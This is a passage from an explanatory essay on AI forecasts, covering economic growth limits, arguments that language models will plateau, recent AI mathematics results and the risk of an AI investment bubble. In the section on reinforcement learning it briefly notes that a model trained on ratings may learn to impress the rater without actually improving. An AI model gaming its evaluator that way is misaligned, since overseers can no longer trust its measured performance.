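The least obvious requirement is continued spending. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) explains it with the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper, and people spend more of their income on things still expensive to produce. Farming is now so productive, and takes such a small share of spending, that doubling its productivity again would barely affect GDP.

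Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half doing desk work and half caring for children and the sick. Each produces one unit, all earn the same wage, and people always want equal amounts of the two services. AI then makes desk workers more productive, while care workers' productivity stays the same. Some desk workers move into care so that the supply of both services can grow together.

| Output per desk worker | Desk workers | Care workers | Total output compared with the start | Share of spending on care |
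|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 1.82 times | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 1.98 times | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 100 | almost 2 times | almost 100% |

Desk work becomes a million times more productive, but the economy only doubles. If this takes 15 years, growth is 4.7% a year, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline. If it takes five years, growth is about 15% a year and then stops. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people want the two services in equal amounts. If they instead kept spending half their income on desk work as it got cheaper, a hundredfold gain in its productivity would raise total output tenfold.

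Computing is the best precedent for the pessimistic version. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US growth stayed at around 2%. Jones blames "weak links", the slow steps that slow down everything else. But AI might not need people to do most of the work around it, as those computers did.

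Jones has since estimated how much weak links could slow future growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the machines doing a given task have historically improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people doing it. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from handing tasks to something that improves faster. Even so, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti's figures imply output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4% adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Moll and Imas's baseline is several times higher, so economists who agree about weak links can still disagree a lot about how much AI will add to growth.

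Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from the long record of 2% growth will want a great deal of evidence before predicting 20%. Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which means they could win even if growth reached 12%.

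### If AI can do every job

But an AI able to do every job would leave no slow sector. In the example, the economy stops at double its original size because only people can do care work. If robots could do it as well as people, that limit would disappear, and the economy could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Moll and Imas agree that this is possible in theory, and show that a standard textbook growth model with seemingly innocuous numbers produces explosive growth once machines can replace labour. They doubt that machines will replace labour so completely or so soon.

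Imas expects human involvement to stay scarce after AGI, and therefore valuable, wherever customers are partly paying for it. People may keep paying to watch a human ballerina, but few will care whether a human made their washing machine. In *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Patel questioned whether such work could ever be a big part of the economy once machines were building the factories, doing the research and coming up with the new ideas.

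If human-only services started at a tenth of the economy, for example, total output could still grow tenfold before they became the limit. Tenfold growth over 15 years is 16.6% a year, well above what Moll and Imas expect. Their baseline therefore depends on something else staying slow, such as the supply of scarce materials or the automation of messy physical jobs. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could reply that it would soon design good robots, but factories would still have to build them in very large numbers.

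Some delays do not come from a shortage of labour. Garicano told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but they would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. An AI doctor running a trial would have to wait as long as a human doctor to learn whether the patients were alive five years later. Regulators might accept shorter trials if AI became very good at predicting the results, though they would probably first want to see it predict many results correctly.

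## The case that current methods will stop improving

Yann LeCun predicts that by early 2027 it will be obvious to everyone that AI needs a new paradigm. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. According to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, a Taiwanese report on one of his interviews, he doesn't expect the new paradigm to be ready by then.

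People who expect a plateau usually mean one in large language models and the systems companies build around them. They often think AI will go further once researchers find a better method, and some are trying to find it. LeCun founded AMI Labs and has raised $1.03 billion for it (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab. Both would benefit if investors lost confidence in language models, much as Anthropic benefits from that confidence.

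Progress could flatten for four main reasons. Language models may lack an ability that no amount of scaling will give them. Companies may run out of good training data. Each further improvement may take so much computing power that it isn't worth the money. And reinforcement learning may work only where a computer can check the answers. These problems would have different effects. A data shortage, for example, should slow progress on nearly everything, while the limit on reinforcement learning should leave mathematics and programming unaffected.

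### Language models may lack an essential ability

LeCun thinks language models can't predict what their actions would do to the world, and so can't plan by comparing the results of different actions. 鉅亨網 gives the example of asking whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun argues that the models reproduce how people write about actions, and that adding search engines or other tools doesn't change how they learn.

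LeCun's alternative is a "world model" that predicts consequences directly. Someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but not which way. His design likewise predicts an abstract description of what will happen and ignores details such as texture and lighting. LeWorldModel, a small system of this kind from March 2026, succeeded 96% of the time on simple control tasks and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. These results are encouraging for robotics but are little evidence that world models will overtake language models at what language models do well.

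Sutton is more concerned with learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he points out that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change while people use it. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argue from a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, so every agent relies on approximations and must keep adjusting them to its surroundings. A new accountant, for instance, spends months learning which of her firm's clients send their records late. A model with fixed weights can use this information only if somebody writes it down and supplies it each time.

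If they are right, language models will keep improving at tasks that resemble their training data and stay poor at unfamiliar ones. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. Scaling barely helped at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called the result surprising and important, and said that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI could do.

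The Decoder reports that Chollet credits "test-time adaptation", which lets a system adjust itself to a problem while working on it, rather than bigger models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he still held that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation. The scores up to GPT-4o support him on pretraining, but AI as a whole didn't plateau, because OpenAI added another method by the end of 2024.

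Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has kept looking for the missing ability. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that models still reasoned well only in areas their knowledge covered. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to explore and work out the goal (ARC Prize 2026). Leading models scored under 1% that spring, according to *AI Frontier Digest*. The low score shows a real weakness at the time, but earlier progress on ARC-AGI-1 shows that such a weakness can disappear quickly.

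### Good training data may run out

LeCun uses a calculation to illustrate the limits of text, and repeated it in an interview covered in 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20–30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three bytes each, that is 60–90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to 115 terabytes, about as much data as the largest language models have read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

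The calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as what she saw in the second before, whereas people write to convey something. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. Companies now train models on images and video too, so a limit on text wouldn't necessarily stop the models from improving.

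Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods which make good use of more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks language models do both. They improved enormously by training on text from the internet, but that text is finite, and he expects their reliance on human writing to hold them back.

AI companies hope to overcome the shortage with synthetic data, which computers generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake". Javed objected that somebody has to decide which data to generate. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, like a bat, a company would need an expert who already understood the problem well enough to simulate it, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need the expert. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that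 engineers have to build the simulations and correct them whenever they differ from real roads.

The shortage has not stopped progress so far, partly because of the better filtering and synthetic text that Patel and Han described. If AI learns to do that work itself, it could fill the role that Javed gives to human experts.

LeCun's favourite counterexample, driving, suggests that AI models are held back by inefficient learning rather than a shortage of data. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk said that AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that nobody yet has a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes people who objected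 that driverless cars already carry paying customers, and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The second objection partly supports LeCun, who thinks language models lack early experience of the physical world.

### Returns to scale may shrink

A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as its developers use more computing power. It is often a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error:

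error = A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 20%, which makes α about 0.097. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical job with 20 steps, all of which the model has to get right.

| Compute | Error per step | Reduction in error | Chance of completing the job |
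|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 12% |
| 10 | 8% | 2 points | 19% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 1.6 points | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.3 points | 35% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 1 point | 43% |

An optimist can point to the constant 20% and call this steady progress. A pessimist can point out that each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the error by less. Halving the error takes nearly 1,300 times as much compute. They are both right about the error, so the useful question is what a lower error makes possible. Here, the chance of completing the job rises by seven or eight points each time, even though the reductions in error keep shrinking. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them.)

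A power law never levels off by itself. Progress stalls if companies can't afford the next tenfold increase, or if the remaining error is unavoidable. Even a perfect model could not predict every word of a text, because the writer could have chosen different words.

The idea that returns were already shrinking became popular in late 2024, when Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that the models underlying ChatGPT were improving more slowly. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, then disappointed many people, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that the causes were temporary, partly because even the richest companies need time to build data centres. Epoch AI blamed competition, saying that OpenAI was in a hurry and that post-training, the stage after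 a model has learned to predict text, takes less time to get right on a smaller model.

In late 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. It is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

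The reports of a slowdown were therefore accurate about OpenAI's pretraining, but they were a poor guide to its models' future abilities. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose steadily, by about 1.2 points a month, from 144.6 in March 2025 to 150.0 that August and 158.6 in March 2026. For most of that year, OpenAI's gains came from post-training and from models that reason before answering.

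Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. OpenAI tested on its own internal code and admits it had little test data. But Microsoft has since scored one of its own models on the same data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so OpenAI is not the only company to reach that level.

OpenAI also expects the measure to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown minimum, and each small drop to bring a larger gain in intelligence. This may be true, but it means a flattening curve would fit both OpenAI's view and the sceptics'.

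### Reinforcement learning may need answers that a computer can check

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks the logic for gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Business strategies have no similar check, so a company training a model on them has to rely on ratings from people or another model, and the model in training may learn to impress the rater without getting better at strategy.

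If this is the main limit, AI will improve quickly in mathematics and programming and level off elsewhere. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI companies, says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. The 2026 results fit that prediction, though they went much further than most people expected.

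Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI's AI resolved the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that OpenAI released about 700 results at once in October. One of October's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems is intractably hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

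On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

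These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about what language models can't do. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued in a paper, mentioned by 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), that language models can't replace human genius because they can't make creative leaps. But a completely new construction looks like such a leap, at least within mathematics.

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but denied that it brings AGI much closer. He argued that AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing similar.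 He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an impressive result that didn't generalise to much else.

The point about human guidance is only partly convincing. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says that he chose the ideas to combine but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's model had worked on most of October's problems after a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz. At the same number of lines per page, that would be about 1,100 pages.

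The comparison with Deep Blue is weak too, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. These results don't show that AI will become equally good at work without a clear test, and models are still much less reliable at loosely specified work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, accepts the limit but expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, which he thinks includes making better AI. If he is right, the need for checking wouldn't stop AI from automating much of AI research, even though experiments are slower and less conclusive than a proof checker.

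### Who has changed their mind

Patel, who long emphasised how poorly models learn, has moved furthest towards expecting superintelligence soon. After o3, Chollet revised his view of what AI could do, but he still thinks pretraining alone will not generalise.

LeCun and Sutton have mostly restated their positions. LeCun grants that language models are becoming very good at writing code, and he would also use them for mathematics and paperwork in the system he proposes, but he still says they won't reach human-level intelligence. In September 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* presented Sutton as believing that language models are a dead end. He has since said that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he still thinks they can't learn on the job.

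Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In a March 2022 article, he said that deep learning was hitting a wall and proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he said every company now does this and none wants to admit it. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

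However, the number of lines of code doesn't show which part does the difficult work. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 developers wrote rules for every case, because a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of the task. Now the model supplies the expertise, and the surrounding program manages permissions, tools and memory. The combination may be the hybrid that Marcus wanted, but the neural network now does much of what developers' rules used to do.

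His argument also makes the prediction of a plateau harder to test. If long reasoning, proof checkers and surrounding software all count as departures from current methods, then current methods could stop improving while AI systems kept getting better every year. Forecasting superintelligence requires knowing whether companies will run out of such additions, which the failure of pretraining alone doesn't show.

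## The case that the AI industry will lose its investors' money

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research who was warning about the American housing bubble as early as 2002, thinks investors in AI will lose a fortune because good AI is cheap. He argues that customers who can do almost everything they want with a very cheap model won't pay the prices OpenAI and Anthropic need, even if the two companies' best models are brilliant. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has a much lower opinion of the technology. He argues mainly from contracts and accounts, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy far more computing power than they can afford.

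Some mainstream economists share the worry but are less certain. The Nobel laureate Paul Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies building data centres will capture enough of the benefit to repay what they spend. Richter (2026), in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who said that even if AI vastly improves productivity, the returns may be smaller or come later than investors expect.

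A weak version of the claim is that some AI companies and some of their lenders will fail. That would hardly be surprising given how much the companies have borrowed, and the industry as a whole could still make money. The strong version is that the leading developers can never earn enough to justify the spending. Baker defends it in Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, where he says it is almost impossible to see how OpenAI and Anthropic could reach the trillion-plus annual revenue they would need to be profitable. Zitron agrees about the developers but doesn't expect the hyperscalers or the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom to go bankrupt, although their shareholders could still lose a lot of money.

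### What the equipment has to earn

Suppose the hyperscalers spend $700 billion in a year, roughly their 2026 total, all on equipment that lasts either five or three years. The yearly cost in the table is depreciation. The companies also have to pay for power and staff, so the revenue they need depends on their margin, which here means the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest.

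| Useful life | Yearly cost of equipment | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $140 billion | $280 billion | $467 billion |
| 3 years | $233 billion | $467 billion | $778 billion |

If the companies borrowed the whole sum at 6%, they would also owe $42 billion in interest in the first year. At a 50% margin, they would need another $84 billion of revenue to pay it.

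Zitron's own estimate is close to the most favourable figure in the table. In Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up*, he calculates that $1 trillion of Nvidia's chips would need customers to spend $360–435 billion a year on computing. The example gives $400 billion at a five-year life and a 50% margin. Those customers include AI developers such as OpenAI, which have to charge their own users more than they pay for computing to cover their other costs.

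The table covers only one year's purchases. If the companies spend $700 billion every year, the annual cost of these purchases will rise until it also reaches $700 billion. Covering that cost at a 35% margin would take $2 trillion of annual revenue. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also says the industry needs $2 trillion a year to recoup its investment, according to The National Memo's *Expert Warns That AI Bust Is Now Inevitable*.

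Joachim Klement, of the investment bank Panmure Liberum, found that the five main hyperscalers would have to add $2–5 trillion to their combined annual revenue of about $1.5 trillion to earn a 10% return, as Mint's *CEA* reports. He also tested analysts' forecasts, in which capital expenditure grows by 20% a year until 2030 and revenue by 15%. Under those forecasts, four of the five companies would lose money on the investment even if every extra dollar of revenue were profit.

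These forecasts assume that the companies' spending will grow faster than their revenue for years, but the companies could cut back if sales were disappointing. The example also overstates the cost because some of the money goes to buildings, which last much longer than chips. Hyperscalers can also use chips to improve search or advertising, and that benefit wouldn't appear as AI revenue. Zitron doubts the benefit is large because he thinks the companies would announce it if it were.

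### Chips that lose value quickly

In the example, the difference between a three-year and a five-year life is $93 billion a year. A chip can stop being profitable long before it breaks. Suppose an owner rents out a chip for $3 an hour and pays $1 an hour to run it. Then a new chip comes out that does three times as much work for the same rent. Nobody has a reason to pay more than $1 an hour for the old chip, which only covers its running cost, so its owner might as well switch it off.

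This problem doesn't depend on AI disappointing anyone. If AI helped engineers design better chips, the old ones would lose value even faster.

The usual reply is that computing power is scarce. As long as there aren't enough new chips, customers will rent old ones for more than $1 an hour, and many simpler jobs don't need the newest hardware. This is a good reply only while the shortage lasts, because if demand fell, old chips would lose their value just when their owners most needed the income.

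Reported profits may not give much warning of losses. A company that expects its $700 billion of equipment to last five years will record a cost of $140 billion a year. If the equipment is worthless after three years, the company will have recorded only $420 billion and will have to write off the other $280 billion at once.

Lenders have partly protected themselves against falling chip prices. Large technology companies have guaranteed the future resale value of chips, according to Mint's account of the Federal Reserve's November report, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). If a company guarantees that a set of chips will sell for $4 billion in three years and they sell for $1 billion, it owes the $3 billion difference. The guarantee protects the lender by moving the loss to the guarantor.

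### Bills fixed years ahead of revenue

Zitron compares the developers' computing contracts with the adjustable-rate mortgages sold before the 2008 financial crisis. Borrowers paid little for two or three years, and then their payments jumped. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise pay little when they sign a contract, and the large bills start when the data centre opens. Many of the contracts seem to be "take-or-pay", which means the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the computing power.

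In *Concentration Risk*, Zitron puts the two companies' commitments at about $1.3 trillion. Using analysts' estimates, he expects them to owe Microsoft, Google and Amazon over $200 billion in 2027 alone. He thinks they would have to grow about tenfold in three years to meet their commitments, and would also have to become profitable eventually.

Tenfold growth is less absurd for these companies than for most. OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to $105 billion, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If it managed that, it would have to grow a little more than threefold over the following two years to reach tenfold. But a company's forecast to investors during a funding round is weak evidence of its future revenue.

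The $1.3 trillion is also uncertain, because more than half of it is OpenAI's projection of its computing spending through 2030, not a total of contracts. Anthropic's share-sale filing is a better source for its commitments. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) reports that the filing lists over $895 billion of them, of which over $435 billion can't be cancelled. Anthropic may therefore be able to cancel about half. That would help it survive, but leave its suppliers with unwanted data centres they had built for it.

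Zitron thinks the suppliers could not find other customers, because he estimates that everyone apart from OpenAI and Anthropic spends only about $22 billion a year on AI computing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says the developers' demand is extraordinary and that a shortage of computing power is limiting their growth. Zitron answers that people also cited a housing shortage in 2005 to argue that there was no bubble.

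People may want more AI than data centres can supply at today's prices, but Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* argues that developers have long sold access for less than it costs them to provide. Demand at a loss-making price doesn't show how much customers would buy at a profitable one.

Better models would make these bills easier to pay if they led customers to buy more. But the timing of that revenue matters too. A developer could be right that its AI will earn $500 billion a year by 2031 and still run out of money in 2028.

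### Customers who live on investors' money

The corporate card company Ramp tracks the spending of more than 70,000 American businesses. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In October, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32.

Zitron thinks many of these big spenders are start-ups that buy AI from OpenAI or Anthropic and resell it at a loss that their investors cover. He compares these start-ups to the homebuyers who got mortgages before 2008 without proving they had any income. His example is Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers. Harvey raised over $800 million in 2025 and finished the year with annualized revenue of about $190 million. If investors stopped funding such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their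 best customers.

The same investors sometimes own shares in both a start-up and its supplier. According to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), the investment firm Coatue helped fund the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, and three months later co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. Cursor spends some of its money on Anthropic's models, which adds to Anthropic's revenue and supports the value of Coatue's shares in Anthropic. But Cursor also has paying customers, so only part of the money it spends on those models comes from its investors.

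The evidence that AI companies depend on start-ups for revenue is weaker than the evidence that spending is concentrated among a few customers. Ramp says the top 1% consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, but a venture-backed company may be profitable or use AI for its own engineering. Zitron admits that he doesn't know how much of the spending comes from AI start-ups, and notes that Ramp's data exclude very large companies such as Microsoft and the major banks. The research firm YipitData found that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers generated 46% of its revenue in August, far below 80%, though that share had nearly doubled in a year.

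If models improve enough, some of these start-ups may be able to charge prices that cover their costs. Others may find that OpenAI or Anthropic has started selling the same product directly.

### Debt and circular deals

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for data centres mostly out of their own profits. By May 2026, their funding needs increasingly exceeded the cash they generated, according to financial advisers at a meeting recorded by the New York Fed (2026). *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve later counted $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing by October.

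Debt makes late revenue more dangerous, because a company that borrowed to build a data centre may go bankrupt before customers arrive. A company that paid for one out of its profits can wait for them, though its shareholders will get a poor return.

Much of the risk lies outside the companies' reported debt. Barr expects the seven largest AI firms to have over $800 billion of debt by the end of 2026, while their leases, guarantees and long-term contracts could exceed $3 trillion. The larger figure is a maximum, not a forecast of losses, because it includes leases on data centres and contracts for electricity that the companies may well use. But it also includes promises to pay if a smaller company can't, which cost the most in a downturn, when many small companies are in trouble at once.

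In a circular deal, a supplier gives its customer the money to buy its products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares in a fast-growing developer, although nobody outside the deal has paid anything yet. The investment was a sensible way to help a promising client if the developer goes on to find plenty of customers, but otherwise the cloud company loses both its investment and one of its biggest customers.

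Real deals are more complicated, but some are very large. Zitron (2026), in *The AI Demand Bubble*, notes that Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Google has invested $10 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $30 billion more. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing power from both Amazon and Google. In The National Memo's *Money Still Not There For Big AI Companies*, Baker adds that Nvidia has arranged $500 billion of bank financing for companies that buy its chips. He asks why Nvidia had to do this if data centres are such a good investment.

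One possible answer is that the borrowers are too young to have the credit ratings that banks want, which is how Kress explains the developers' difficulties. Circular deals are also too small to account for most of the demand. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* reports a speech in which Barr put these investments at more than $100 billion in total. Even if the developers had spent none of that money, it would cover only about half of what Zitron expects them to owe in 2027. They have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

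Barr is less worried about direct losses on loans, because debt still funds a limited part of the boom, and he accepts that demand may eventually exceed the new capacity. His view counts against the most alarming predictions but is consistent with the weak claim. Smaller companies with poor credit are the most likely to fail, and their borrowing costs have already risen sharply.

### Why Baker thinks good AI will be cheap

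Investors could still do well if OpenAI and Anthropic found enough customers willing to pay high prices. Baker doesn't think they will, because of competition from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He says the best American models cost up to $40 per million output tokens. At the low end, he calculates that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash could write 75 papers of 20 pages each for a total of 47 cents.

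OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, at about 50 cents per million output tokens. Baker points out that to earn $500 billion a year at this price, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens. That is enough to give every person on Earth about 25 of those papers a day.

The number is less absurd than the comparison suggests, because people don't have to read most of what AI writes. An agent, an AI that carries out a long task by itself, may produce a huge amount of text while it tests and corrects its own work. Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold by 2030, according to Mint. But if token prices fell by 90% over the same period, spending would grow only 2.4-fold, far less than the tenfold growth that Zitron thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need.

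Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, and cheaper AI might likewise lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total. In October, the average price of tokens in Ramp's data fell by 21%, so usage had to grow by about 27% just to keep spending level. Spending rose by 1.65%, which means that usage grew very fast, but only slightly more than enough to offset the lower prices. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said the paradox had broken, though he allowed that this might be temporary.

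Agents that work day and night could change this, but Ramp's economists found little sign of them in the weekly pattern of AI use. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. This suggests that employees still start and supervise most of the work. Agents could still be important, though, since an engineer who starts ten agents every Monday morning would produce the same pattern.

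A better reply to Baker is that some customers need the best model. Suppose a software fault would take an engineer two days to fix, at a cost of $1,500. A leading model can fix it for $200, using 5 million tokens at $40 per million. If no cheaper model can do the job, $200 is a bargain. But once a model priced at 50 cents per million tokens can do it, the fix costs only $10, even if that model needs four times as many tokens.

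Ramp's data support this reply for now. The most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before, although Baker says almost no one has any use for them. Firms could have bought much cheaper models but evidently thought the advanced ones were worth the extra money. Some of these firms may have been careless. In CounterPunch's *Does US AI Depend on Big Companies Throwing Money in the Toilet?* (2026), Baker describes companies that rewarded employees simply for using a lot of AI, including Amazon, which had a leaderboard. He expects firms to become stricter as they examine their bills.

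There are signs that American firms are already switching to cheaper Chinese models. CNBC figures reproduced in The WinePress' *AI Bubble* show that on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, Chinese models' share of American firms' token use has stayed above 30% every week since early February, compared with an average of 11% over the previous 12 months. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, because the platform is designed to make switching easy. Chinese models' share of spending is also smaller than their share of tokens, because their tokens cost much less.

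The gap in quality may also be closing. In Eurasia Review's *Is CoreWeave's Very Bad Week The Beginning Of The End*, Baker says DeepSeek's latest model performs about as well as the leading American models and would cost less than a tenth as much for many tasks. American developers also compete with each other, and Persuasion reports discounts of up to 75%. It argues that no developer has a lasting advantage to protect its prices. A developer might still outlast its rivals and then charge what it likes, as Google did in internet search, but companies could always download a good open-weight model instead.

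Baker's argument therefore holds even if AI improves very quickly, provided cheap models improve just as quickly. It would fail if the leading developers stayed far enough ahead, even without a permanent monopoly on any one task. If cheap models caught up after six months, a developer could charge high prices for those six months and then release a better model that did something new. It could repeat this as long as each lead earned enough to pay for the next. A stall in progress would end the cycle, because cheap models would catch up and the developers would have nothing better to sell.

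## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI is making the leading companies' research much faster, they are more likely to stay ahead of cheap models, and superintelligence within a few years is more likely. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

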